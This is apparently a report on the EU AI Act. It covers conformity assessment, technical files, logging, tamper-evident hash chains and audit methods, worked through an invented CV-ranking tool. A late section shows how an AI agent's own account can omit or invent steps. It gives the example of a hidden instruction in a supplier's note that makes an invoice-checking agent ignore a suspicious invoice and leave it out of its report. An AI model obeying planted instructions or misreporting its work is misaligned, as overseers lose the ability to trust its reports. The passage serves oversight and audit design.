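A national authority must designate notified bodies for each type of system they assess, and member states have been slow to set up the designation process. The European Union cited this delay as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. It is uncertain how many bodies will be ready when the duties begin.

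The amendment is meant to relieve the shortage by letting bodies designated under product laws apply once for both designations. It also lets them assess AI in those products before they have an AI Act designation, provided that authorities have already checked criteria such as their independence and expertise. They must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the permission lasts 18 months, so it would end about half a year before the duties for such products start in August 2028. If so, it helps only manufacturers that want an early assessment. It does not help biometric providers, who need a body designated under the AI Act and whose duties start sooner.

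The Commission's main cost estimate, from its 2021 proposal for the Act, put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, with verification adding €3,000 to €7,500. At the top of both ranges, the total is 8.5% of the system's value. The figures predate the final text and are little help in estimating costs for a small company that has to build a quality management system from nothing. The amendment allows small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked firms to simplify some elements of their quality management system.

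For the CV tool, the employer's costs probably matter more. The proposal estimated that users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. In the invented example, 1,800 hours of reviews a year would cost €54,000 at €30 an hour. Even if the assessment were free, the employer would still have a strong reason to shorten the reviews.

### Should providers assess themselves?

Lawmakers explained in a recital to the Act why most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Professional certifiers had experience in product safety, but hiring and credit software pose different kinds of risk, so the EU limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A body that has spent decades testing lifts may have nobody who can tell whether a hiring tool's ranking disadvantages older applicants. The provider has the data, the test results and the engineers. It is liable if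 it signs a false declaration, and an authority can demand the file, inspect and impose fines. Requiring certification when there are too few certifiers would also keep good systems off the market, and small vendors would find it hardest to wait.

The main argument for an outside assessor is that the requirements are vague, so careful readers of the same file can reach opposite verdicts. A provider that has spent two years on a product and has customers waiting can reach the favourable verdict in good faith. It has also chosen the threshold, the test set and the person who checks. A rejected applicant sees none of this and may never suspect that the software was at fault, so complaints are a poor way to find mistakes. By the time an authority investigates, the tool may have ranked millions of people.

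Paying a third party does not guarantee a better check. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, monitored its quality system. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that, under the rules then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices. Annex VII gives assessors of AI systems stronger powers, including the power to run their own tests, but in most cases the provider still chooses and pays the assessor.

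Much of the disagreement depends on facts that nobody has yet. One is how often a competent outsider would fail a system that its provider had passed. Another is how many systems the authorities will inspect without waiting for a complaint, because providers will respond to the threat of inspection only if inspections happen. A third is whether notified bodies can hire people who understand both machine learning and discrimination in recruitment.

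Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move employment and the other non-biometric uses to notified bodies without a new law, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether the bodies have enough capacity. The 2026 amendment kept this power. To use it well, the Commission would need authorities to re-examine a random sample of self-assessed systems, because complaints and scandals alone would give a biased view of how well internal control works.

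The case for third-party assessment of hiring tools is strongest for properties such as accuracy and score differences between groups, which an outside assessor can check by repeating tests on the provider's data. The case is weaker for human oversight, because the recruiters who would oversee the tool start using it only after the sale.

### The route for the CV-ranking tool

Article 43(2) requires the vendor to use internal control, so it cannot choose the Annex VII route even if it wants a certificate. The 2026 amendment therefore introduced a list of codes for designating notified bodies that has no category for recruitment.

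A change in the product could change the assessment route. If the vendor added a video feature that estimated candidates' ages from their faces and sorted them by age, the tool would probably count as biometric categorisation. Because the standards are incomplete, the vendor would then need a notified body. The feature would also create legal risk under discrimination law.

The vendor should use EN 18286 for the quality management system, however a court might rule on the presumption. It has to write its own audit criteria for Articles 9 to 15, borrowing from the drafts where they help. It should date and finalize these criteria before testing. Once the Commission cites a standard on accuracy or oversight, the vendor can compare its thresholds with the new ones and raise any that are too low.

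The vendor may also choose to hire an outside auditor. The audit does not replace the declaration, but it can make the declaration more credible if the auditor repeats the tests instead of only reading the file. The employer should ask in its contract for the results, the criteria and the list of standards applied. The Act entitles the employer to instructions for using the tool, but gives it no general right to see the technical documentation on which the vendor based its self-assessment.

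## Checking the technical documentation against the system

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool must write a technical file showing that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15 before signing its declaration of conformity. Anyone who checks the file, whether vendor staff, an official or a hired auditor, will learn more by comparing it with the tool than by reading it alone.

### What the file must contain

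The provider must draw up the technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The documentation must be clear and complete enough for an authority or notified body to assess compliance from it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents under nine points.

| Point | Required content |
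|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions, software, hardware, user interface, instructions for use |
| 2. Development | Methods, models or tools from other companies, design choices and trade-offs, architecture, origin and labelling of data, oversight measures, planned changes, cybersecurity, and test procedures with logs and all test reports, dated and signed |
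| 3. Operation and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures, input data |
| 4. Metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 system |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead |
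| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The monitoring system and plan |

Small and medium-sized firms may provide all this on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union extended the option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm. Notified bodies must accept the form. A small vendor must still show that its tool complies, so an examiner can test its claims the same way as a large company's.

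The provider must keep the file for ten years after placing the system on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* page. It must also keep the declaration, the quality management documents, and records of any decisions a notified body issued or changes it approved. Each member state sets rules for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. Financial institutions keep the file with the records they already hold under financial services law.

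The list in Article 18 does not include the model or the test data. A vendor could therefore hold a signed test report from eight years ago and have no way to repeat the test. The vendor should archive each released version with its test set and code. It may have to delete CVs sooner because they are personal data, so building part of the test set from invented applicants helps.

### Following a claim to the running system

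Well-written documentation is weak evidence that a system works as described, since a language model can write it for systems that do not exist, as one did for *AIReg-Bench*. An examiner therefore needs to connect the text to something outside it. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) quotes a recital of the AI Act that gives traceability as one of the purposes of documentation. For a single claim, the examiner can proceed as follows:

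1. Pick a claim that could turn out to be false, such as an accuracy figure. "We take accuracy seriously" gives the examiner nothing to follow.
2. Identify the version of the system that the claim describes.
3. Find the exact test data. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, will differ if anyone has altered the data since the test.
4. Open the log of the test run and recalculate the figure from the individual results.
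5. Check who signed the report and when. The date should fall after the test and before the release.
6. Repeat the run with the same version, data and settings.
7. Find out which version customers are actually using.

The repeated run may not match the original exactly, because language models can give slightly different outputs for the same input. The examiner should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Comparing the results case by case also helps, because two runs can each get 1,820 of 2,000 applications right but make errors on different applications.

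This procedure exposes unsupported claims but not bad results that the vendor left out. To find those, the examiner has to start from the vendor's list of all test runs and look for each one in the file.

An examiner can't trace every claim in a long file, and a small sample can miss many errors. If one claim in ten is wrong, an examiner who traces ten at random has a 35% chance of finding no error. With thirty claims, the chance falls to about 4%. In addition to the random sample, the examiner should trace the claims that matter most to applicants, such as those about accuracy for different groups.

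### An accuracy figure for the wrong version

Suppose an official examines the CV tool in September 2028. According to the file, the tool agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 91% of applications. The vendor's minimum is 88%. The figures are invented.

| Step | What the official examines | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy section of the file | 91%, for version 3.2 |
| Test data | Fingerprint of the 2,000 test CVs | Matches the archived set |
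| Test run | Log of 28 February | 1,820 correct, version 3.2 |
| Sign-off | Test lead's signature, 3 March | After the test and before the release on 10 March |
| Repeated run | Version 3.2 on the same CVs | 1,817 correct, within the agreed margin of 10 |
| Version in use | The employer's live system | Version 3.4, since 12 June |
| Changes | The vendor's release history | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 appear as "minor improvements", with no test reports |

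The official finds the mismatch only at the sixth step, when looking at the employer's live system. The earlier steps reveal no problem because the file is consistent and the accuracy figure is correct for the version it describes. However, this employer stopped using that version three months earlier.

The official then runs version 3.4 on the same CVs, and it gets 1,720 right, or 86%. There are now two findings. The vendor has not met Article 11's requirement to keep its file up to date, and the current version falls below the vendor's own accuracy threshold. If version 3.4 had scored 93%, only the finding about the file would remain. The official should also ask why the release manager, whose job includes blocking any release that the file does not describe, allowed two such releases.

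The employer could have noticed the problem earlier. The vendor must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the employer can ask which version that figure describes and compare it with the version number on its own screen. A vendor with many customers may have several versions in use at once, so an examiner should ask for a list of all of them.

### Signs of a weak file

Providers do not have to publish their technical files, so the best evidence on the quality of AI documentation comes from public documents. For example, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content using a template from the AI Office. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) scored five such documents on up to 242 points, covering qualities such as clarity and completeness. The summary for Apertus,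 a Swiss family of models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document that Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary.

Asked whether public data had gone into training, Microsoft gave a generic answer in the Phi-4 document, writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". An examiner can spot such text by mentally replacing the company's name with a competitor's. If the sentence would be just as true, it contains no information about the system. Other signs are a lack of numbers, dates and version names, and references to outside documents in place of an answer. Blankvoort and colleagues took points off another summary for such references.

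Their sample is small. They scored the documents by reading them, so a high score does not prove that the contents are true. In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although the duty already applied to new models. The AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026.

Templates help vendors avoid leaving sections empty, but a vendor can still fill every section with generic text. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the AI Act that cover a system's whole life, including monitoring after release, because earlier templates had left parts of it out.

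Some vendors will write the technical documentation after the system's release. Verma and colleagues link poor documentation partly to the speed of the industry, where developers often work on several projects at once. A risk assessment written a week after the release may be accurate, but it cannot have influenced the decision to release. Typical signs of late writing are a dozen documents created on the same day, a risk register that nobody ever revised, and a text dated March that mentions a feature added in June. The examiner can compare the documents' dates with records that are harder to backdate, such as the change history of the code.

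Missing negative results are harder to detect because the remaining text may all be true. Suppose a tool is right about 88% of applications and the vendor tests it on ten different sets of 200 CVs. The best of the ten results will typically be around 91% by chance alone. A vendor that reports only this result makes the tool look better without inventing anything. Annex IV guards against this by requiring "all test reports". An examiner should be suspicious if there are gaps in the numbering of the test runs or if every test in the file was a success.

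Developers also choose which problems to mention. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reviews research on model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, performance and limits, and cites one study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. To find omissions, an examiner can compare the file with an independent list of topics. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) provides such a list of 43 ethical requirements, drawn from 26 guidelines, existing documentation frameworks, earlier studies and ten model cards.

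### When the vendor builds on another company's model

The vendor may have built its ranking on another company's language model. The vendor then has to explain in the file how it used and modified that model, but may know little about how the supplier trained it.

Under Article 53 of the Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model must give vendors enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. The only details required about the training data are its type, its origin and how it was selected and cleaned.

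The vendor might therefore learn that the supplier used filtered web pages and licensed books. It could not check how those texts portray women in engineering, or whether they include some of its own test CVs, which would inflate the accuracy figure. Punzi and colleagues point out that authorities can obtain more information than the vendor can, including the supplier's reasons for its main design choices. The vendor is still legally responsible for the finished tool.

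A contract is supposed to fill the gap. The Act requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply fully (European Commission, *Article 25*). The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the inputs covered. The Act does not specify what the agreement must include about training data, so those terms depend largely on bargaining power, and a small vendor has little when negotiating with a large model developer. The AI Office can publish voluntary template terms, but Punzi and colleagues noted in 2026 that it had not yet done so.

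Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the Annex XII duty unless the model poses systemic risks. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The vendor may then get less documentation but can examine the model directly.

Stronger duties apply when a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of the new system. The chatbot's original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

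Many vendors have no contract with the model's developer, because they buy access through a cloud service or another company's product. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that each company should get the information from its own supplier and pass it on. This is more practical than asking a vendor to negotiate with companies it cannot identify. But Schnurr would limit the Article 25 duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so the vendor would depend on whatever the intermediary had negotiated. The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which sell such products or services. For very sensitive information, Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify it confidentially, and the vendor could cite the result in its file without seeing the data.

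Missing information about the training data does not necessarily put the vendor in breach. Under Article 10, if developing a system does not involve training a model, the data requirements apply only to the test data. Punzi and colleagues apply this rule to a recruitment tool that uses another company's model without further training. The vendor can still test how the model behaves, for example by changing an applicant's name or removing one item from a CV and comparing the scores. The vendor should separate its own test results from the supplier's statements in the file, and give the source and date of each statement. If a vendor describes the supplier's data confidently but cites no source, the examiner should ask how the vendor knows.

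The supplier can also replace the model behind an online service while the vendor's tool remains at version 3.2. The version numbers would then match even though the tool had changed. To detect this, the examiner needs both the vendor's version number and the supplier's identifier for the model. The vendor should fix the model version by contract if it can, and otherwise repeat its accuracy test at regular intervals.

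### What a perfect file cannot show

Even if every claim in the file is correct and every customer uses the documented version, the 91% figure measures only the system's agreement with a panel of recruiters, and with any prejudices they have, on 2,000 chosen CVs. It may also be too high for an employer whose applicants differ from those in the test set, for example because many write in a second language.

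The file also contains little evidence about the people who use the tool. Annex IV requires the vendor to assess which oversight measures the tool needs, and the vendor can do that without meeting the employer's recruiters. If a recruiter rejected 60 applicants on a Friday afternoon in June, an examiner would need records from that afternoon to investigate whether the recruiter opened the CVs first.

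## What logs must record and when they can be trusted

An examiner needs a log to find out what a recruiter did on that Friday afternoon in June. A log is a record that software writes automatically as events happen. Under the AI Act, the vendor must build logging into the tool, and both the vendor and the employer must keep the logs they control. The Act specifies little about what the logs must contain and does not require anyone to make the entries hard to falsify.

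### Who must record what, and for how long

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of daily use.

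The article does not list which events to log for most systems, so the vendor has to work them out from these purposes. For example, the employer can monitor the reviews only if the software records when a recruiter opened each CV.

The Act sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on station cameras with a list of wanted people. Its logs must record:

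- the date and time at which each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The minimum leaves out inputs that produced no match. This limits how many passers-by end up in the log, but it also prevents examiners from using the log to find wanted people whom the system missed.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 19, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An authority can obtain the provider's logs by reasoned request.

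If the vendor runs the ranking on its own servers and recruiters work in the employer's software, each company logs only part of what happened. An examiner can combine the two logs only if both identify each application by the same number. The company that supplies the underlying language model has no duty under Article 19 unless it is also the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor may therefore be unable to find out later which model the tool used, so it should log the model's identifier with each use.

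Six months is short compared with the ten years the vendor must keep its technical file. An applicant who complains eight months after a rejection may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. An employer that recruits graduates once a year could not use a six-month log to compare two rounds of hiring, so it has a good argument that its purpose requires keeping logs for longer.

### The draft logging standard

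ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, would fill in some of the missing detail, but it is not finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the draft had reached the final stage before publication, and StandICT.eu's page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it at that stage.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to its international counterpart for technical content and adds the link to the Act that can create a presumption of conformity. iTeh Standards lists 30 May 2027 as the planned date for prEN 18229-1. If that date holds, the Commission will have about six months to review and cite the standard before the duties start for the CV tool.

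VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, under which routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the German standards institute, lists more specific triggers, including software errors, user requests and their results, possible attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended field, and drift in the model's behaviour. It also lists a clause on monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies, which is useful because a logger that fails silently may leave gaps that nobody notices for months.

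For errors, the draft calls for details such as the severity, the failed operation and any attempt to recover. It also covers timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the draft does not impose a fixed format, so two vendors could follow the standard and produce logs with quite different fields. Under Article 13, the vendor's instructions must describe, where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

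### A log entry for one decision

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise in how people delegate to the system and oversee it. The log entry below therefore covers both the CV tool and the recruiter. All the values are invented.

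| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 61,338 |
| Application | A-20417 |
| Input | Fingerprints of the CV file and of the text extracted from it; 4 of 4 pages read |
| Tool version | 3.4 |
| Underlying model | The supplier's identifier for the exact language model |
| Output | Score of 41, below the cut-off of 55; proposal to reject |
| Reviewer | Recruiter R-07 |
| CV opened | 16 June 2028, 15:02:10 |
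| Provisional decision | Interview, 15:05:31 |
| Score shown | 15:05:32 |
| Final decision | Reject, 15:05:40 |
| Stated reason | "Too little experience" |

The recruiter had the CV open for more than three minutes, decided to interview the applicant, and reversed that decision eight seconds after seeing the tool's low score. One such log entry proves little, because the score may have drawn attention to a real weakness, but hundreds would suggest that recruiters defer to the tool.

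The vendor's technical file described version 3.2, so an official could also have discovered from the version number in this entry alone that the employer was using a different version.

The entry has two input fingerprints because the tool does not score the CV file directly. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages: extracting the text, converting it into numbers, scoring, shortlisting, and the human decision. If the first stage drops an applicant's last job, the score will be wrong even though the scoring works as designed. An examiner who has the archived CV and extracted text can use the fingerprints to confirm that both are the originals, then compare them to see where the error arose.

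The software should write one log entry when the tool ranks the application and another when the letter goes out. If it writes everything at the end, a crash halfway through leaves no record of the application.

### How a hash chain makes changes visible

Anyone who can edit the database can change "Interview" to "Reject" in the provisional decision, and the entry will look normal. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, written *H*, computes a short fingerprint from any data. In a chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

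h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number *i*, h_i is its fingerprint, and h_(i-1) is the previous fingerprint. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

In a toy version, each entry is a score, and *H* multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the score and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts at 0.

| Entry | Score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes the first score to 61 |
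|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 61 |
| 2 | 78 | 65 | 05 |
| 3 | 55 | 10 | 90 |

Changing the first score changes every fingerprint after it, even those of unedited entries. If the culprit edits only the score, an examiner who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 1. If the culprit also corrects the first fingerprint, the mismatch moves to entry 2. With this toy function, other scores that also end in 10 are easy to find. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, and nobody has a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

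The chain's owner can still alter the first entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. An ordinary laptop can do this for 40,000 entries in about a second. The new chain is consistent, and an examiner who sees only that version has nothing to compare it with. The owner can also cut off the last 500 entries, since the shortened chain is consistent too.

An outside witness solves this problem. Every night the employer sends the latest fingerprint to an independent organisation, which stores it with the date. If the employer later rebuilds the chain, the new chain's fingerprint for that night will not match the witness's copy. The witness receives only one short code a day, so it learns nothing about the applicants.

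The design in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a Merkle tree. The software combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint remains, which the witness holds. To prove that one entry among 40,000 belongs to the log, the employer needs to supply only about 16 other fingerprints, so it can show an examiner one applicant's record without revealing the rest.

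A witness cannot detect a false entry that the employer wrote before sending the fingerprint. If the employer sends fingerprints nightly, someone who regrets an afternoon decision can change the record until that evening. Hourly fingerprints would shorten this window, but the employer could still program its software to record reviews that never happened.

Attested hardware addresses such fabrication. The logging software runs in a protected area of a processor, which issues a signed report stating which code is running. The examiner compares this report with the published fingerprint of the approved code and checks that the key used to sign the log entries belongs to that code. If nobody has compromised the hardware or its keys, an entry with a valid signature must have come from the approved code. Even then, the examiner cannot tell from the entry whether the recruiter read the CV.

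### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could falsify it without detection. They apply a similar scale to the independence of auditors.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | The system itself, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs under the provider's control | The operator, the host or the provider |
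| 2 | Signed entries in a log with an outside witness | The provider, by inventing entries before the witness receives the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records produced in attested hardware, or with a mathematical proof of which model produced the output | Someone who has compromised the hardware or its keys |

A hash chain that only its owner holds remains at grade 1, since the owner can rebuild it after altering a record. A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. If the vendor's ranking log has a witness but the employer keeps the recruiters' decisions in a spreadsheet, the claim that recruiters reviewed every rejection gets grade 1.

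Article 12 requires logging but doesn't require that tampering be detectable, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 concern attacks by unauthorised third parties, and VDE lists access rights, secure storage and backups as the draft standard's protections. These measures help against intruders and accidents. But an employer that has let its recruiters rush is authorised to use the system and has a stronger motive than an intruder to alter the log.

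Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grade 2 as a provisional minimum for high-risk systems, arguing that it would give the logs value as proof. In their model, even an auditor appointed by a regulator never discovers that an operator has rewritten an ordinary (grade 1) log, because they assume that rewriting one leaves no trace. In practice, a rewritten log may conflict with records that the operator does not control, such as the dated rejection letters in applicants' inboxes. Ordinary logs therefore have some value as evidence, especially where outsiders hold matching records. No outsider holds a record of when a recruiter opened and closed a CV, so a witness is most useful for those entries, and sending one code a night takes few resources.

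### What an AI agent wrote and what it did

Suppose the vendor replaces the ranking tool with an AI agent that reads applications, answers applicants' questions and sends letters. The agent also writes explanations as it works, such as "I compared the CV with all six requirements and found two missing." An examiner may read these explanations first because they are in plain English and seem to answer the question directly.

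On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an agent's own narrative is grade 0. The agent can leave out a step, describe one it never took or give a reason that had no influence on the result. In their example, an agent checks a company's invoices and writes a monthly report of the exceptions it finds. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent ignore a suspicious invoice, the report will omit that invoice too, because the same system does the checking and the reporting.

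Other software can record the agent's actions. The document store logs which files the agent opened, and the mail server logs which letters it sent. If the agent wrote that it had compared the CV with six requirements, but the document store's log doesn't show that it opened the CV, the examiner should trust the log. The agent's operator could still alter these logs, so they need a witness too.

A witness or attested hardware can prove that the agent produced a particular explanation at 14:07, but the explanation may still be false. It is most useful as a lead: if an agent writes "the certificate check is slow, so I will skip it", the examiner knows to investigate the certificate check. Much the same applies to the "stated reason" in the recruiter's entry, which the recruiter typed after seeing the score.

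### A log can be genuine and incomplete

A log that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a verification company's software read 3,413 public web addresses, 4,734 times in all, and computed a fingerprint of each response. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The content of the other eight exceeded the limit after decompression.

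The fingerprints of the partial readings were correct, and a witness or attested hardware would have confirmed them, because nobody had tampered with anything. The figures come from the company's own report and concern web pages, so they do not show how often AI logs have this fault, but the CV tool could easily have it too. If the tool reads only the first three pages of a CV, the fingerprint of the extracted text will still match those three pages. The example entry therefore includes "4 of 4 pages read".

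Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching three statements to every important record: whether the reading finished, which population the record comes from, and what was left out and why. Without these statements, the record is evidence only about what the software observed.

### The 800 missing applications

To check whether a log is complete, an examiner needs a count from another source. In this invented example, an employer's application portal sent 40,000 confirmations of receipt in a year. The ranking log has entries for 39,200 applications, so 800, or 2%, are missing. The mail server sent 36,000 rejection letters, but the log holds only 35,200 decisions to reject, each with a recruiter's name. All 800 missing applicants therefore received a rejection without a recorded review.

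The examiner should match application numbers one by one instead of comparing totals, because duplicates and test applications can offset missing records in the total. Similarly, checking only page length would have missed almost every change in the verification company's data, since 294 of the 298 pages whose fingerprint changed between readings had exactly the same length as before.

Suppose the 800 had sent their CVs as scanned images, which the tool could not read. The tool gave them a score of zero and sent the letter through an error routine that bypassed both the log and the review queue. Applicants with foreign degrees had sent 600 of the scans, because their certificates existed only on paper.

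| Group | Applications | Missing from the log | Got through | Success rate in the log | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign degree | 4,000 | 600 | 350 | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Everyone else | 36,000 | 200 | 3,650 | 10.2% | 10.1% |

The missing 2% of cases contain every failure of the control and the whole difference between the groups. The log therefore wrongly shows that the two groups do equally well and that a recruiter reviewed every rejection. An auditor who samples from the log cannot discover this, however large the sample, because the 800 missing cases are not in the log.

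The events missing from a log are often unusual ones, since the fault that prevents logging may also disable the control. Neither a hash chain nor entry numbers can reveal an event that the software never recorded, although a gap in the numbers can reveal that someone deleted an entry.

Some gaps in the log have harmless explanations. If the logger failed for one weekend, the missing applications will all carry that weekend's dates, and the recruiters' decisions may survive in a backup. Applicants who withdrew before the ranking could also be missing, but that probably isn't the explanation here because these 800 received rejection letters. If the employer cannot account for the missing records, the examiner should report 800 rejections with no evidence of review, because rating the log "98% complete" would make the problem look trivial.

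### Data protection and storage

Complete logs kept for a long time help examiners but conflict with EU data protection law, under which organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it. The CV tool's log contains applicants' scores and records each recruiter's work to the second. The European Commission's *Article 26* page confirms that the six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not explain how to weigh an applicant's request for deletion against an examiner's need for evidence.

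Separating the data reduces the conflict. The employer can use application numbers in the log and keep the list of names elsewhere, where fewer people can open it. It can also put only the CVs' fingerprints in the hash chain and store the CVs outside it. When the employer deletes a CV, the chain still verifies because the fingerprint has not changed. The examiner can then confirm that the CV existed but can no longer judge whether the rejection was reasonable.

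A fingerprint can also reveal what an entry contains. If the entry is only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone can compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The software should add a secret random number to each personal record before computing its fingerprint, and delete the number together with the record. The remaining fingerprint may still be personal data if anyone can link it to the applicant.

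A log that times every review also affects recruiters, because employers can easily use it to monitor their performance. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. Employers would also be wise to limit who can see individual recruiters' times. If recruiters expect the log to affect their pay, they may leave files open to look thorough, which would make the times less reliable as evidence.

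Storage cost is a weak objection to logging for a tool like this. At three entries per application and two kilobytes per entry, 40,000 applications a year produce 240 megabytes of logs, which fit on a cheap memory stick. The CVs themselves, at half a megabyte each, take up 20 gigabytes. Cost matters more for systems that process video, or for AI agents that generate long transcripts. According to VDE, the draft standard calls for long-term storage only of logs that the organisation needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

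Retrieving logs may be harder than paying to store them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An examiner can test this by naming one application from five months ago and asking the employer to produce the log entries for it by the end of the day.

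## Testing whether a control works in daily use

Good records do not guarantee that recruiters review applications carefully. Suppose the employer's log records a median review time of four seconds. The employer could still find any log entry within the hour, have an outside witness hold the fingerprints, and match every rejection letter to an earlier decision with a recruiter's name on it.

An auditor now has to find out whether the recruiters oversee the CV tool or just approve its proposals without reviewing them. Financial auditors have long-established methods for checking that a control ran, but further tests are needed to check that the person running it paid attention.

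### What an operating test adds

Sending a trial rejection letter through a test copy of the software shows that the review queue can hold it back, but the auditor needs real cases to learn whether recruiters used the queue properly all year. AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard ISA 330, requires evidence of how a control was applied at relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or what.

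Auditors test a control's design first, because a badly designed control can run perfectly and still let errors through. Under the standard, they then test the operation only of controls they consider suitably designed. If the employer changed the control during the year, the auditor has to treat the old and new versions separately. For example, if the software began hiding the tool's score from recruiters in April, good results from May don't show whether the earlier version worked in February.

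*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the IAASB's international standard for assurance work outside company accounts, makes a similar distinction. For reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, auditors must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that the organisation has put them in place. They must also test whether the controls work in operation if they intend to rely on them or if other procedures cannot provide enough evidence. For limited assurance, the lower level, they may rely more on questioning staff and test controls less. A buyer should therefore check whether an assurance report states that a control "operated effectively" over a named period or only that it existed on a certain date.

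### Five ways of gathering evidence

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that auditors of large online platforms adopted from financial auditing. The table shows how each applies to the recruiter's review, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks recruiters how they review a rejection | How they understand the control | They may describe the policy instead of their practice |
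| Observation | Sits beside a recruiter for a morning | That the recruiter can do the review properly | It covers one morning, and people work differently when watched |
| Inspection | Reads logs, decisions and case files | That someone recorded a decision, and when | A careless click can leave the same record as a careful review |
| Confirmation | Asks applicants when their letters arrived | Dates that the employer cannot alter | Outsiders do not know what happened inside the company |
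| Re-performance | Has an experienced recruiter decide the same cases again, without seeing the score or the first decision | Whether the decision was sound | A recruiter who never opened the CV may have reached the right decision by following the tool |

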